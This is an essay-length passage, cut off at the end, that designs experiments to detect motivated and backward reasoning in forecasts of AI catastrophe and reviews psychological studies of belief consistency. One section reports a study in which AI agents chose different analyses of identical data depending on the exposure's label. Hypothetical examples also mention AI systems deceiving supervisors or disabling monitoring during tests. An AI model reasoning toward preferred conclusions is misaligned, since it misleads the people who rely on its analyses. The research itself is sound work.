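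An order test can also miss motivated reasoning. If a motive affected only someone's starting belief, she will respond to new information exactly as an unbiased person with the same starting belief would. Bruno settled on 5% years ago, so he might show no order effect today even if he chose that number to please his colleagues.

The contrast between the two studies is a reason for caution about the judgment of people who argue publicly about AI. A company spokesperson or a campaigner for a pause reads most new research already knowing which side she will have to defend. Little and Nunnari speculate that politicians and activists may be more prone to biased processing than ordinary voters because they spend so much time arguing. But advocates usually choose their side, often after looking at the evidence, so the results for randomly assigned sides may not apply to them. Besides whether people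 argued, the studies also differed in how much information they gave participants. The endorsement study gave them one argument to interpret, while the arguing study gave them four pieces of information, which left more room for bias.

An experimenter could adapt the arguing study to AI by assigning people to argue that the risk of catastrophe is high or low. Some would learn their side before reading evidence about alignment and society's response, and others would learn it afterward. Everyone would then privately estimate how likely each premise is. If the two sides differed more on the premises when people learned their side first, the conclusion they had to defend probably affected how they read the evidence.

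### Moral cases and the principles behind them

Philosophers are a useful comparison for AI forecasters because both are experts who give conclusions and general claims to support them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers pairs of moral cases in different orders. In the Switch case, someone saves five people by diverting a runaway boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the Push case, someone saves the five by pushing a man in front of the boxcar. Of the philosophers who saw Push first, 73% rated the two actions morally equivalent, compared with 54% of those who saw Switch first.

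The researchers later asked about the doctrine of double effect, the principle that using a death as a means of saving others is worse than causing one as a side effect. This principle would justify treating the two cases differently. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012), 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the principle, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. When the researchers ordered two pairs of cases to shift opinion in the same direction, the gap grew to 70% against 28%. It was nearly as large among philosophers with a PhD who specialized or claimed competence in ethics.

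This is close to fitting premises to a conclusion, because the judgments about the cases are conclusions and the doctrine is a premise that would support them. The order of the cases seems to have changed the judgments and, through them, people's views of the doctrine, even though the order is not evidence about morality. The groups had the same information, since everyone had seen all the cases by the time they considered the doctrine.

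Jeremy Pierce, commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, objected that finding the principle behind one's judgments about cases may be the right way to do ethics. Reflective equilibrium works partly like this, but it requires judgments that deserve some trust. A judgment that depends on which story someone read first gives a principle little support. Schwitzgebel replied that a principle adopted this way could still happen to be true.

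A later experiment did not reproduce the effect on the principle. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, questioned people with graduate degrees, 497 in philosophy and 921 in other subjects. The order of the cases again changed how people judged them. Across both groups, 45% rated Push and Switch as equivalent if Push came first, and 24% if Switch did. But 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if Switch came first and 62% if it came second, a small difference in the opposite direction to the earlier result.

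The 2015 experiment doesn't show that the earlier effect was a fluke, because it included only 66 philosophers who were both unaware of the earlier research and tested in conditions close to the original ones, too few for a proper comparison. It also found that the cases philosophers read had some influence on the principles they endorsed. Of those who had read the Push case, 22% said that harming someone face to face is better than harming them impersonally, compared with 32% of those who had read about dropping someone through a trapdoor. But the different cases may have brought different reasons to mind.

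The effect on judgments of individual cases is better established, and later studies have confirmed it, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021). In the 2015 experiment, the effect was no smaller among philosophers who considered themselves experts on these problems or said they already had stable opinions. Asking people to reflect and making them wait 15 seconds before answering didn't reduce it either. AI forecasters therefore shouldn't assume that expertise or brief reflection protects them from it.

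The philosopher Regina Rini finds such results puzzling, because an expert who has answered a question many times should be able to remember the answer. In the discussion under Schwitzgebel's reply to critics, Rini says it would be strange for Peter Singer to work out again whether saving a drowning child is like giving to the poor. Someone who has published a P(doom) may likewise repeat it whatever the order of the questions, in which case the absence of an order effect would show only that she remembers her number.

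### Asking for the estimate or the premises first

An experimenter could randomly assign AI forecasters to estimate the overall probability of catastrophe either before or after estimating the probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises. A third group would estimate only the overall probability, and a fourth only the premises. Their answers would show what people say when they don't have to reconcile the two sets of estimates, and whether expecting more questions affects the answers that the first two groups give first.

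Suppose people who give only an overall estimate typically say 5%, while people who rate only the premises typically give probabilities that multiply to 16%, as Bruno's first guesses did. Each account then makes a different pair of predictions about the answers people give second.

| Explanation | Overall estimate given after the premises | Product of premises given after the overall estimate |
|---|---|---|
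| Forward inference | 16% | 16% |
| Backward inference | 5% | 5% |
| Disposition | 5% | 16% |
| Wish to look consistent | 16% | 5% |

If people reason forward, thinking about the premises first changes their overall estimate, but giving the estimate first doesn't change their judgments of the premises. If they reason backward, the reverse is true. A disposition affects each answer separately, so the order makes no difference. People who mainly want to look consistent will adjust whichever answer they give second.

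A researcher needs to use both orders to tell these explanations apart. Open Philanthropy asked Carlsmith's reviewers for the premises first. With that order alone, a researcher can't tell whether reviewers reasoned forward from the premises to the overall estimate or chose an estimate that would look consistent with them. Asking only for the overall estimate first would make it impossible to distinguish reasoning backward to the premises from the same wish to look consistent.

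Real averages would fall between the figures in the table. A group with equal numbers of Farahs and Brunos would have similar averages to a group of people who care a little about looking consistent. The experimenter could distinguish these groups by letting everyone revise any answer at the end. Farah would change her overall estimate and Bruno would change his premises, regardless of which they gave first. Someone who only wants to look consistent has no reason to favor either change, and might revise whichever answer is easier. Hiding earlier answers, or waiting a week before asking the remaining questions, would also reduce the pressure to be consistent.

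Anchoring could produce the same pattern as a wish to look consistent. People may write smaller numbers for the premises after writing 5%, and a larger overall estimate after writing six numbers between 65% and 95%. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found a similar pattern in choices between rescue programs. People tend to prefer a gamble when a question describes the outcomes as deaths and a sure result when it describes them as lives saved. When participants had just answered one version, their answers to the other shifted toward the usual answers to the first.

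Reversing the wording of some premises would help detect anchoring. The experimenter could also have another group estimate six unrelated probabilities about as high as those of the premises, such as the chance of rain in various cities, before estimating overall AI risk. If this group's estimates of AI risk rise as much as those of people who first estimated the premises, thinking about the premises probably contributed little to the increase.

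The experimenter could ask about a catastrophe with an unfamiliar definition or deadline, so that forecasters can't repeat a published number. For example, they are unlikely to have memorized a probability that AI will kill between 5% and 20% of humanity by 2047. The experimenter would also have to change Carlsmith's premises to match, since the product of their probabilities applies only to the outcome he defined.

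### Committing to a conclusion in advance

A researcher can also ask people what they would conclude if a premise were true, then compare this with what people conclude when they learn that it is true. Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, used this method with 2,000 Americans on nine issues, including taxes, policing and climate change. For example, they asked people to guess how many of the past 20 years NASA counted as the hottest on record. One group then gave its opinions about climate change, and another did so after learning that the answer was 19. A third group, which was not told the answer, said what it would believe if the answer were 19, and did the same for two other possible answers.

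On average across the issues, people in the hypothetical group expected the facts to change their views meaningfully, but people who actually learned the facts had views statistically indistinguishable from those of people who hadn't. The gap between expected and actual change was larger for facts that didn't suit the participant's politics, which Lilley and Wheaton take as evidence of motivated reasoning.

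Some of this gap may have a less damning explanation. Asking people about three possible answers in turn may suggest that the number ought to matter, so they may overstate how much they would change their minds. Lilley and Wheaton also classified a fact as unfavorable if it was further from the typical guess on the participant's side than from the typical guess on the other side. Unfavorable facts were therefore more surprising, and if people overstate every change by a similar proportion, the gap would be larger for those facts even without a motive.

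Lilley and Wheaton then told the hypothetical group which answer was true and asked for their actual opinions. The gap between people's predictions and their actual opinions nearly disappeared on the question they had answered hypothetically. Wheaton calls this tying people's hands, according to UCLA Anderson Review. But the gap was almost as large as before on a closely related question they had made no prediction about. For instance, someone who had said what she would believe about whether climate change is happening had not committed herself on whether governments should act. A week later, much of the gap had returned even on the original question, though it was still smaller than on the related one.

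The effect was narrow and partly temporary, which suggests that people were mainly trying not to contradict themselves. The wish to look consistent can spoil a question-order experiment, but it may be useful here if it makes people stick to a conclusion they reached before they knew whether they would like it.

Conditional forecasts about AI, such as those from the eight-week debate between skeptics and concerned participants, could serve the same purpose. If Bruno uses Carlsmith's figures, his estimate assuming the third premise is true should be

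0.65 × 0.80 × 1 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 12.8%

If researchers later establish that safe systems are much harder to build, and he has learned nothing else, he should therefore raise his estimate from 5% to about 13%. To stay at 5%, he would have to lower his probability for another premise, and the change would be visible if he had already committed to a probability for it.

Lilley and Wheaton's results suggest asking participants for commitments on the overall estimate, each of the other premises and any related question of interest. The experimenter and participants should also agree beforehand on who will decide whether a premise has proved true. Otherwise Bruno could keep his estimate by saying the new evidence isn't what he meant by "much harder".

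Because commitments weaken within a week, forecasters may need to see their earlier answers when the evidence arrives. Showing these answers to a randomly chosen half of the forecasters would measure how much the reminder matters. Comparing both halves with a group that never made conditional forecasts would show whether making them had any effect. The study would be quicker if it used an experiment whose results are due next month rather than a premise that might take ten years to settle.

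People can have good reasons to depart from a commitment, since the event that settles one premise may also be evidence about another. The experimenter should record these reasons and compare forecasters who receive the same evidence. If people with low estimates usually end up below their commitments and people with high estimates usually end up above them, the evidence alone is less likely to explain the departures.

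Committing in advance can also help people judge backward inference. Before learning his colleagues' estimates, Bruno could state how he would change each premise if they said 5% and if they said 40%. If he then makes the changes he described, he is still reasoning backward, but he can't have invented them to protect a number he already held.

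## Holding the evidence fixed while changing what it supports

People who have settled on a conclusion may judge evidence against it more strictly than evidence for it. To test this, an experimenter can give everyone the same evidence and vary only which conclusion it supports. For example, two groups of AI forecasters could read about the same safety test, with one group told that the AI system passed and the other that it failed by deceiving its supervisors. If people with low estimates of the chance of catastrophe think the test was better designed when the system passed, and people with high estimates think so when it failed, their conclusions may be affecting how they judge the evidence.

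*At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) combined 51 political experiments of roughly this kind. People tended to judge information more favorably when it suited their politics. The average correlation was .245, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation in their judgments. Liberals and conservatives were about equally biased.

Druckman and McGrath point out, though, that people who want only to be accurate can judge the same evidence differently if their prior beliefs differ. In *Reasoning about climate change*, deliberating seemed to make people rely more on their party, but this effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for prior beliefs. A study can avoid this problem by using a message that people's prior beliefs give them no reason to trust or distrust, or by measuring prior beliefs separately and recording how each person or AI system reaches a conclusion.

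### Messages above or below a person's own guess

Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, took the first approach. One question gave the US murder and manslaughter rate in 2008, 54 per million people, and asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. (It was 53.) Each question had three steps:

1. The participant states her median, a number that she thinks the answer is equally likely to be above or below.
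2. She reads either that the answer is greater than her guess or that it is less. The message comes from True News, which is always right, or Fake News, which is always wrong. The computer picks the source at random and doesn't tell her which it picked.
3. She estimates the probability that the message came from True News.

More accurate answers gave participants a better chance of winning a $10 bonus.

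Suppose a participant's median is 50, she thinks the two sources are equally likely, and she reads that the answer is greater than 50. True News would send this message if the answer is above 50, and Fake News would send it if the answer is below 50. She considers each of these 50% likely, so Bayes' rule gives

P(True News | "greater") = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

The calculation is the same if she reads "less", so she should answer 50% either way. If she trusts the message more when it suits her party, her evidence doesn't justify the difference.

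This works only because the message refers to her own median. If the experimenter had chosen the number 50 and she was 80% confident that the answer was higher, she should assign an 80% probability that the message came from True News if it said "greater" and 20% if it said "less". That 60-point gap would be correct, though it would look like bias.

The median also accounts for legitimate backward inference. If Bruno's colleagues have given him good reason to expect AI to be safe, he should already have used that reason when he stated his median for any related quantity, so it can't also justify trusting a reassuring message more than an alarming one.

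Thaler ran the experiment online in June 2018. Of the 987 people who passed the attention checks, 897 preferred one party to the other. They thought messages that suited their party were 9.1 percentage points (standard error 0.6) more likely to come from True News than messages that didn't. The gap was clear on eight of nine political topics and larger among strong partisans. People trusted messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the center of the United States, less than messages that suited their party and more than messages that didn't. In a replication a year later, the gap was 7.1 points on questions with the original wording and 3.5 points on the other political questions.

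The bias probably wasn't just a way of expressing support for a party. Half the participants also gave a second guess, and they were more likely to change their guess in their party's direction. People who only wanted to make a political statement could have done so with their first guess. Participants also lost money by trusting messages selectively. They averaged about 66 points per rating, but would have earned 75 by answering 50% every time.

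The design's main weakness is its reliance on people to state their medians correctly. A small error in the wrong direction could explain the whole result. If a Republican's stated guess actually left a 54.5% chance that the answer was on the Republican side, he should give True News 54.5% after a welcome message and 45.5% after an unwelcome one, a 9-point gap. This could happen if people guess quickly, then drift toward their party's view when they reconsider the question on the next screen. Thaler considers this unlikely, partly because participants spent about as long on welcome messages (14.6 seconds) as on unwelcome ones (14.8 seconds). But people could spend equal time on both and still drift the same way. Asking for the median twice, a few minutes apart, before showing the message would help rule this out.

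### A version for an AI premise

An experimenter can't use this method on the overall estimate of catastrophe. To send a True News message, the experimenter would have to know already whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2070, and nobody could score the answers for decades. A catastrophe also either happens or doesn't, so there is no number to place above or below a median.

Instead, the experimenter could ask about a number that somebody already knows and that bears on a premise. Suppose a developer has finished a safety test but hasn't published it. An AI system had 1,000 opportunities to disable its monitoring, and participants guess how many times it tried. This bears on Carlsmith's third premise, about how hard it is to build safe systems. Bruno's median is 40. If he puts a 60% chance on the message coming from True News when it says "less than 40", but would put only 45% on it if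 it said "more than 40", he trusts the message that fits his low estimate of catastrophe 15 points more. Since he sees only one message per question, the experimenter would have to measure this gap over many questions or many people. The experimenter pays everyone when the developer publishes the result.

Participants may disagree about which message is alarming. Robins became more optimistic about one of his claims after a series of AI incidents, because the incidents had made people pay attention. The experimenter should therefore ask participants beforehand, perhaps by a week, whether a high number would raise or lower their estimate of catastrophe.

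Hoping that AI will turn out well may not be enough to produce a bias. Thaler (2020), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, used the same method with more than 1,500 people on topics such as infant mortality and survival rates for childhood leukemia. Participants rated good news 0.2 points less likely to be true than bad news, well within the margin of error. In the same research, participants favored news that suited their party by 5.3 points and news that they had done well on the questions by 8.5 points.

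A member of the public who simply wants to survive might show no bias, while a forecaster known for a particular P(doom) might show a large one. If that estimate is high, her bias could favor bad news. Studying only the public could therefore miss bias in the people whose estimates get the most attention.

There are far fewer AI forecasters than American partisans. If 100 forecasters answered about as many questions each as Thaler's participants did, the standard error would be roughly 1.8 points. A 9-point gap would then be easy to detect, but a 3.5-point gap would be borderline. Forecasters who understand the method may also answer 50% every time, which would hide any bias they have when judging ordinary evidence. Thaler (2024), *Data and Code*, provides the files from the original analysis.

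### The same data under different labels

People who receive a one-line message can do little except decide whether to trust it. Forecasters usually also have to choose what to read and how to analyze it, and a conclusion could influence each choice. Yang (2026) studied such choices in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, but the subjects were four AI agents, systems that can write and run their own code. The results aren't evidence about human forecasters, although researchers could use the same design with people.

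Yang first measured the agents' prior beliefs by having each one compare pairs of claims 162 times on each of three topics. The agents then analyzed artificial data, with 1,800 runs in the main experiment. In the medical task, they used 20,000 patient records to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. Every version had the same numbers and differed only in the exposure's label, which was alcohol use, COVID-19 vaccination or "exposure X". All four agents had rated alcohol the most likely of these to cause the cancer and vaccination the least likely.

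Yang built the data so that the exposure caused cancer. Agents could find the effect by adjusting for patients' characteristics from before the exposure. If they also adjusted for doctor visits and medication recorded afterward, the estimated effect shrank. In a second dataset, which the agents analyzed in another 600 runs, the exposure had no effect, but adjusting for the later measures could make it look harmful.

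The table compares the alcohol and vaccination labels. "Harm gap" is how many percentage points more often agents concluded the exposure was harmful when it was labeled alcohol. The other columns show how often agents' preferred analyses included the later measures, first for alcohol and then for vaccination.

| Agent | Harm gap, real effect | Used later measures, real effect | Harm gap, no effect | Used later measures, no effect |
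|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 | 6% / 66% | 24 | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70 | 0% / 8% | 44 | 12% / 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 88 | 40% / 72% | 56 | 20% / 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0 | 0% / 0% | 6 | 0% / 0% |

The agents' conclusions also tended to follow their prior beliefs on the other two topics. They estimated more manipulation when the same election data came from Venezuela than when it came from the United States. They rated an attack more likely to succeed when Turkey was attacking Cyprus than when China was attacking Taiwan.

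Different conclusions can be reasonable here because alcohol is a known cause of throat cancer, so an analyst doesn't need much new evidence to conclude that it is harmful. Using a different method for each label is harder to defend. An agent might think that alcohol and vaccination require different adjustments, but it should then make the same choice for each label in both sets of data. GLM-5.2 used the later measures more often for vaccination when they hid a harmful effect, but used them only for alcohol when they created one. Gemini followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude's preferred analysis differed greatly between labels in the first set but not at all in the second.

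Yang's logs also show how many commands the agents ran after they first ran the right analysis. When the effect was real, all four ran more commands if the label was vaccination than if it was alcohol, and Claude averaged 4.5 for vaccination and 1.1 for alcohol. When there was no effect, three of the four ran more commands for alcohol, but Claude's averages of 1.65 and 1.52 were almost the same.

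Yang calls this "suggestive evidence" of motivated reasoning, which seems about right. An impartial analyst could also treat an implausible result as a sign that something is wrong with the method, and so choose different methods for the two sets of data. But the agents in this task could read that the visits and medication were recorded during follow-up, which was a reason to leave them out whatever the result.

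Giving an agent less discretion reduced the effect of the label. GLM-5.2's harm gap fell from 88 points to 72 when Yang told it to estimate the total effect of the exposure, and to 54 when the instructions also said that the visits and medication came after the exposure. Even then, the agent found vaccination harmful in only 46% of runs, compared with 100% for alcohol.

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, 161 researchers in 73 teams were given the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Because all the teams worked on the same question, comparing them can't show how changing the label would affect an analysis.

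In a version for AI forecasters, participants could analyze artificial records from two methods of training AI. Half would see a column labeled "deceived its supervisor", and the other half would see it labeled "admitted a mistake". The same numbers would suggest to the first group that the second method makes systems less safe, and to the other group that it makes them safer. The experimenter could tell participants that the data are artificial, toss a coin for the label in front of them, and pay them for finding the effect built into the numbers. Their beliefs about real AI systems would not affect the right answer, so differences between the two groups' answers would be hard to justify. But people may care less about a result they know to be artificial, so a real motive might have no effect.

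### Rating a premise before knowing what it supports

An experimenter can also ask people to judge evidence before they know which side it favors. *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022) reports four experiments of this kind with 4,010 people. Participants rated the methods of a politically relevant study either before or after they learned its results. One of the rated studies found that capital punishment reduces murder rates, and another found that trigger warnings don't reduce anxiety.

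Celniker and Ditto (2024), in *Of preferences and priors*, conclude from four experiments that people's preferences and prior beliefs independently biased their ratings of studies. Prior beliefs had more influence when participants already knew the results. Most of the bias came from low ratings of studies with unwelcome results rather than high ratings of studies with welcome ones.

Some critics argue that a person who is confident in a belief can reasonably think less of a study that contradicts it. Celniker replies that a study's sample size is the same whichever way the results come out. This reply works well for questions about sample size but less well for ratings of overall quality, since a surprising result can be a sign of a hidden flaw.

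To adapt this to AI, the experimenter could hide what a premise supports instead of the results of a study. Everyone would rate a claim such as "Training that makes an AI system behave well in tests usually fails in unfamiliar situations." Half would see it in a survey about the reliability of software. The other half would first learn that it is a premise in an argument that AI will cause a catastrophe. The experimenter would have asked for everyone's direct estimate of catastrophe some weeks earlier, among questions on many other subjects. The answers might look like this:

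| Earlier estimate of catastrophe | Rating without knowing the connection | Rating after learning it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 55% | 45% |
| High | 65% | 72% |

The gap between the two groups grows from 10 points to 27 after they learn about the connection. Forward inference or a shared disposition could explain the original 10 points, but neither easily explains the additional 17. If the word "catastrophe" had merely made people gloomier, both groups' ratings should have risen.

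This would be good evidence of backward inference, but not necessarily of rationalization. If Farah has independent evidence against a catastrophe, learning that a claim supports predicting one gives her a reason to doubt the claim. The experimenter would need to ask what her low estimate is based on, or use Thaler's method to look for a bias that such evidence can't justify.

Specialists are the hardest people to test this way, since anyone who has read Carlsmith's report would recognize his premises. Narrower technical claims might work if their connection to catastrophe isn't obvious. Another option is to have one group of specialists rate the design of an alignment experiment before it has results, and another group rate the same design after seeing them. The first group may still have a good idea of what the results will be, which would partly defeat the blinding.

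### Recording the steps of reasoning

Yang could examine how the agents worked because the computer recorded every command. An experimenter could study people in a similar way by giving them a library of articles and an online form for entering a probability for each of Carlsmith's six premises. The software would record which articles they opened, every change they made to a probability, and when they stopped.

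These records would be most useful if the form showed a running product of the six probabilities to a randomly chosen half of the participants. Bruno would see 16%, think it was too high, and lower his probabilities for the third and fifth premises. Without the running product, he might leave them alone. If people who can see the product make more changes that bring it closer to their earlier direct estimate than people who can't, the estimate is probably influencing the premises. The log could also show whether people stop reading as soon as the product looks right, which was Shapira's complaint about how Robins searched for additional considerations.

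A log of searches doesn't show whether someone kept looking out of bias or sensible caution. It also omits anything participants remembered from earlier reading, and they may not have read every article they opened.

Response times are even harder to interpret. *How People Reason About Stare Decisis* describes research in which people spent longer reading information that conflicted with their attitudes. They may have been looking for flaws or needed more time to understand an unfamiliar view. Similar response times don't rule out bias either, since Thaler's participants spent about as long on messages they trusted as on messages they didn't.

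Participants could also think aloud as they fill in the form, which would avoid some of the memory errors that Holyoak and Simon found. If Bruno says "16% can't be right" and then lowers his estimate for the third premise, that is strong evidence that he is working backward. If he never mentions the total, he may still be working backward, because people can't report an influence they aren't aware of.

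Talking may also change how people reason, as explaining the altered answers did in the Lund experiments. The experimenter should therefore ask only a random half of the participants to think aloud, and ask them to say what they are thinking without justifying it. If the two halves give different probabilities, thinking aloud has affected the participants' reasoning. When a participant's explanation conflicts with the log, the logged order in which she changed the numbers is usually better evidence.

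## Running a combined study and reading its results

Trying to shift one belief and then measuring another can show whether the first influences the second. A researcher can also show people that their premises are inconsistent with their overall estimate, then record which they change. This reconciliation test is most useful as the last step of a longer study, because people change inconsistent beliefs for many reasons.

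### McGuire's studies of related beliefs

The psychologist William McGuire studied a similar question in the mid-1950s and published the work in 1960. He treated related beliefs as parts of a syllogism: A is true, and if A is true then C is true, so C is true. He thought people often hold inconsistent beliefs because they never consider them together, so asking about all of these beliefs within a short time should make them notice the conflict and change at least one belief. McGuire called this the Socratic effect, and Simon and Holyoak report that his participants' beliefs did become more consistent after he asked about them.

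McGuire also tried to change one belief and looked for effects on others. He recalls in *Thought Systems* (1999) that such a change tended to affect related beliefs that nobody had mentioned. He pictured beliefs as a loosely linked network through which a change spreads gradually. On this view, persuading someone of a premise may change their belief in the conclusion less than it should, or only after a delay.

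To know how far the conclusion should move, a researcher needs an equation. Robert Wyer extended McGuire's model with one, described in Wyer and Albarracin (2005), in *Belief formation, organization, and change*:

P(C) = P(A) × P(C | A) + P(not A) × P(C | not A)

The last term covers the ways C could be true without A. If evidence changes P(A) and nothing else, then

change in P(C) = change in P(A) × [P(C | A) − P(C | not A)]

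Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 13% if safe AI is much harder to build and 1% if it isn't. If evidence raises her probability that it is much harder from 40% to 60%, her overall estimate should rise by 0.2 × 12, or 2.4 percentage points, from 5.8% to 8.2%. If it rises by only 1.2 points, she has made half the adjustment she should have.

When Wyer's experiments changed people's premises, their conclusions changed roughly as the equation predicts. People can clearly reason forward, though some of these experiments used invented stories, so nobody had a settled conclusion to protect. The equation was typically accurate to within 5 percentage points, which is impressive for everyday beliefs, but many people's entire estimate of AI catastrophe is below 5%.

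Later tests showed limits to the Socratic effect. In 1972, Rosen and Wyer questioned people twice, a week apart, and found their beliefs more consistent the second time. Henninger and Wyer found in 1976 that this happened only if people had stated the conclusion before the premises. If the premises came first, people's answers were already consistent in the first session. Wyer and Albarracin suggest that people find it easier to fit a conclusion to premises than to fit premises to a conclusion. Forward inference predicts this pattern, which is a reason not to assume that most people reason like Bruno. In 2000, Norenzayan and Kim found the effect among Western participants but not Asian ones, so researchers studying forecasters from many countries shouldn't assume that everyone will want to remove an inconsistency.

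People can also hold inconsistent beliefs when nobody points out the inconsistency. *Do Whales Have Hair?*, by Sommer and Lombrozo, reports two preregistered experiments, with 500 and 274 participants, in which some individuals held inconsistent beliefs at the same time. A gap between someone's premises and her estimate of AI risk may therefore mean only that she has never compared them.

### The order of the sessions

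A combined study could run as follows:

1. In the first session, a random half of the participants estimate Carlsmith's six premises, and the other half estimate the probability of catastrophe directly. Both sets of questions appear among questions on other subjects.
2. A week later, each half answers the set it hasn't seen.
3. In a third session, everyone answers both sets again. They also give a range they would find reasonable for each answer, say what their direct estimate is based on, and estimate the risk from routes outside the six premises.
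4. In the fourth session, a third of the participants receive an uninformative push on the direct estimate, a third receive evidence about one premise, and a third receive neither. Everyone then answers both sets again.
5. The experimenter shows a random half of each group their implied and direct estimates and invites them to change any answer, or none. The other half are only asked to check their answers.
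6. Participants explain their changes after making them.
7. A month later, everyone answers once more without seeing the earlier figures.

The first two sessions are separate because answering questions can make people think of related ones they weren't asked. *Effects of reporting beliefs in syllogistically related propositions* found that people who had reported beliefs in some parts of a syllogism were more likely to think, wrongly, that they had also seen the missing part. In a 1984 experiment by Wyer and Hartwick, people connected an effect with its cause in memory when they judged how likely the effect was, but not when they judged how likely the cause was. Asking about catastrophe may therefore remind people of the premises more than asking about the premises reminds them of catastrophe, which is a reason to randomize the order.

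The experimenter has to apply the push before revealing the gap, because beliefs may become harder to change once people have made them consistent. McGuire found in 1964 that attacking a belief made people more resistant to later attacks, including ones that used different arguments. He thought this was because they had practiced defending it. Wyer and Albarracin propose that the first attack may also have led people to remove inconsistencies that would have made the belief vulnerable.

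The other half in step 5 is needed for comparison because of the Socratic effect. By the fourth session everyone has answered all the questions several times, and some people will have made their own answers more consistent without being prompted. Others, when asked to check their answers, will remember something they had overlooked, such as a safeguard that makes the fifth premise less likely. So only the additional change among people who saw the gap can be attributed to seeing it.

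Showing people their own figures may make them reluctant to change either one. Hessler, Simon and colleagues (*Belief Change and Memory for Previous Beliefs*) ran an experiment on beliefs about television violence and found that a persuasive text changed participants' beliefs less if the researchers first told them what they had believed. The experimenter could withhold the numbers from some participants and tell them only that their premises imply a higher risk than their direct estimate.

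Participants explain themselves last because explaining an inconsistency can make it harder to detect afterward, as Khemlani and Johnson-Laird found in five studies (*Hidden conflicts*, 2012). The experimenter also can't rely on participants to remember what they changed. In *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, Wolfe and Williams had people read a one-sided text about whether spanking is effective and then recall their earlier beliefs. They concluded that the readers were poorly aware of having changed their minds.

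Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* includes an extra question from Good Judgment that asked superforecasters to report a gap between their premises and their direct estimate, but not to close it.

### From 12% and 3% to 4%

Suppose a forecaster called Ines gives the six premises probabilities of 75%, 90%, 50%, 60%, 60% and 99%, which multiply to 12%. Her direct estimate of the same outcome is 3%. When she sees both figures, she lowers two premises and raises the direct estimate slightly.

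| Answer | Before seeing the gap | After |
|---|---|---|
| Third premise: safe systems much harder to build | 50% | 30% |
| Fifth premise: humanity permanently disempowered | 60% | 33% |
| Implied estimate | 12% | 4% |
| Direct estimate | 3% | 4% |

Her implied estimate was four times her direct one. The share of this gap that each side closed, in logarithms, is:

- Premises: ln(12/4) / ln(12/3) = 1.10 / 1.39 = 79%
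- Direct estimate: ln(4/3) / ln(12/3) = 0.29 / 1.39 = 21%

The premises' share of the gap depends on the scale. The premises closed 8 of the 9 percentage points, or 89%, but percentage points make a drop from 12% to 11% look as large as one from 2% to 1%. In log odds, which also work for probabilities near 100%, the premises' share is 80%.

Some people will close only part of the gap. If Ines had finished with an implied estimate of 6% and a direct estimate of 3.5%, she would have closed 61% of it, and revisions to her premises would have accounted for 82% of that change. An experimenter who insisted that the two estimates match would lose this information and might push people into changes they don't believe in.

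### Why the premises might give way

Ines trusted her 3% more than her premises, but she could have been right to. One possibility is that the implied estimate was simply less precise. It is a product of six uncertain answers, and their errors accumulate. If both figures are imprecise measures of the same underlying belief and their errors are independent, a sensible compromise gives each one weight according to its precision. The premises should then close this share of the gap:

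variance of implied estimate / (variance of implied estimate + variance of direct estimate)

The repeated questions let us estimate these variances. On a log scale, the variance of a single answer is half the average squared difference between a person's answers in two sessions. Suppose people's implied estimates typically change by a factor of 2 between sessions, and their direct estimates by a factor of 1.4. The variances are then about 0.24 and 0.057, and changes to the premises should close about 81% of the gap. Ines's 79% is almost exactly what we would expect from someone who cared only about precision. If the two figures had been equally noisy, she should have settled on 6%, and her stopping at 4% would need another explanation.

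But repeating an answer reliably doesn't make it accurate. Bruno will say 5% every time, so by this calculation he should never change it. The ranges people give in the third session help here, as do questions with an unfamiliar deadline.

Noise also affects who appears to have a gap. Many people with the largest gaps in one session will have given answers that happened to err in opposite directions that day, and their gaps will usually shrink the next time, whatever the experimenter does. The experimenter should therefore use answers from one session to select people and answers from another to measure their gaps.

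Routes to catastrophe outside the premises can also cause a gap, but they can't explain Ines's, because they can only add to her 12%. If she thinks there is a 1% chance of catastrophe when the six premises don't all hold, Wyer's equation gives a total of 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.01, or about 12.9%. Omitted routes can explain the opposite gap, in which someone's premises imply 3% but their direct estimate is 12%. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* argues that Carlsmith's list is framed around avoiding catastrophe rather than reaching a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and that this may bias readers toward low estimates. A reader who agrees might well trust a higher direct estimate.

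A study can control for this by asking separately about the risk from other routes and subtracting it before comparing. If one of Ines's three percentage points came from other routes, 2% would be the figure to compare with 12%, and she would have revised her premises to fit an even lower number than it seemed.

Ines may also have independent grounds for 3%, such as the judgment of forecasters she has reason to trust. Her answer in the third session shows whether she cited such grounds before she knew about the conflict, but not whether they justify her revision, since a person can name a respectable source and still be attached to the number for other reasons. The random push helps because no evidence supports the part of an estimate that came from a ticket.

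Suppose the push raises direct estimates like hers from 3% to 4.5%, and people then close the gap in the same proportions as before. They would settle on 12^0.21 × 4.5^0.79, or about 5.5%, while people without the push would settle on 4%. A random number would have raised the final premises by more than a third. Independent evidence for the original 3% can't explain that difference, because random assignment makes such evidence equally common in both groups.

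This would show rationalization in the sense that part of the conclusion had no evidence behind it, but not that anyone was dishonest or even careless. A participant who doesn't notice the ticket's influence may treat her current estimate as a summary of everything she has read about AI, which would usually be reasonable. The session a month later would show whether the influence lasts longer than the week over which Strandberg and colleagues tracked the effect in their study.

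### How many people the study needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two equal groups, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

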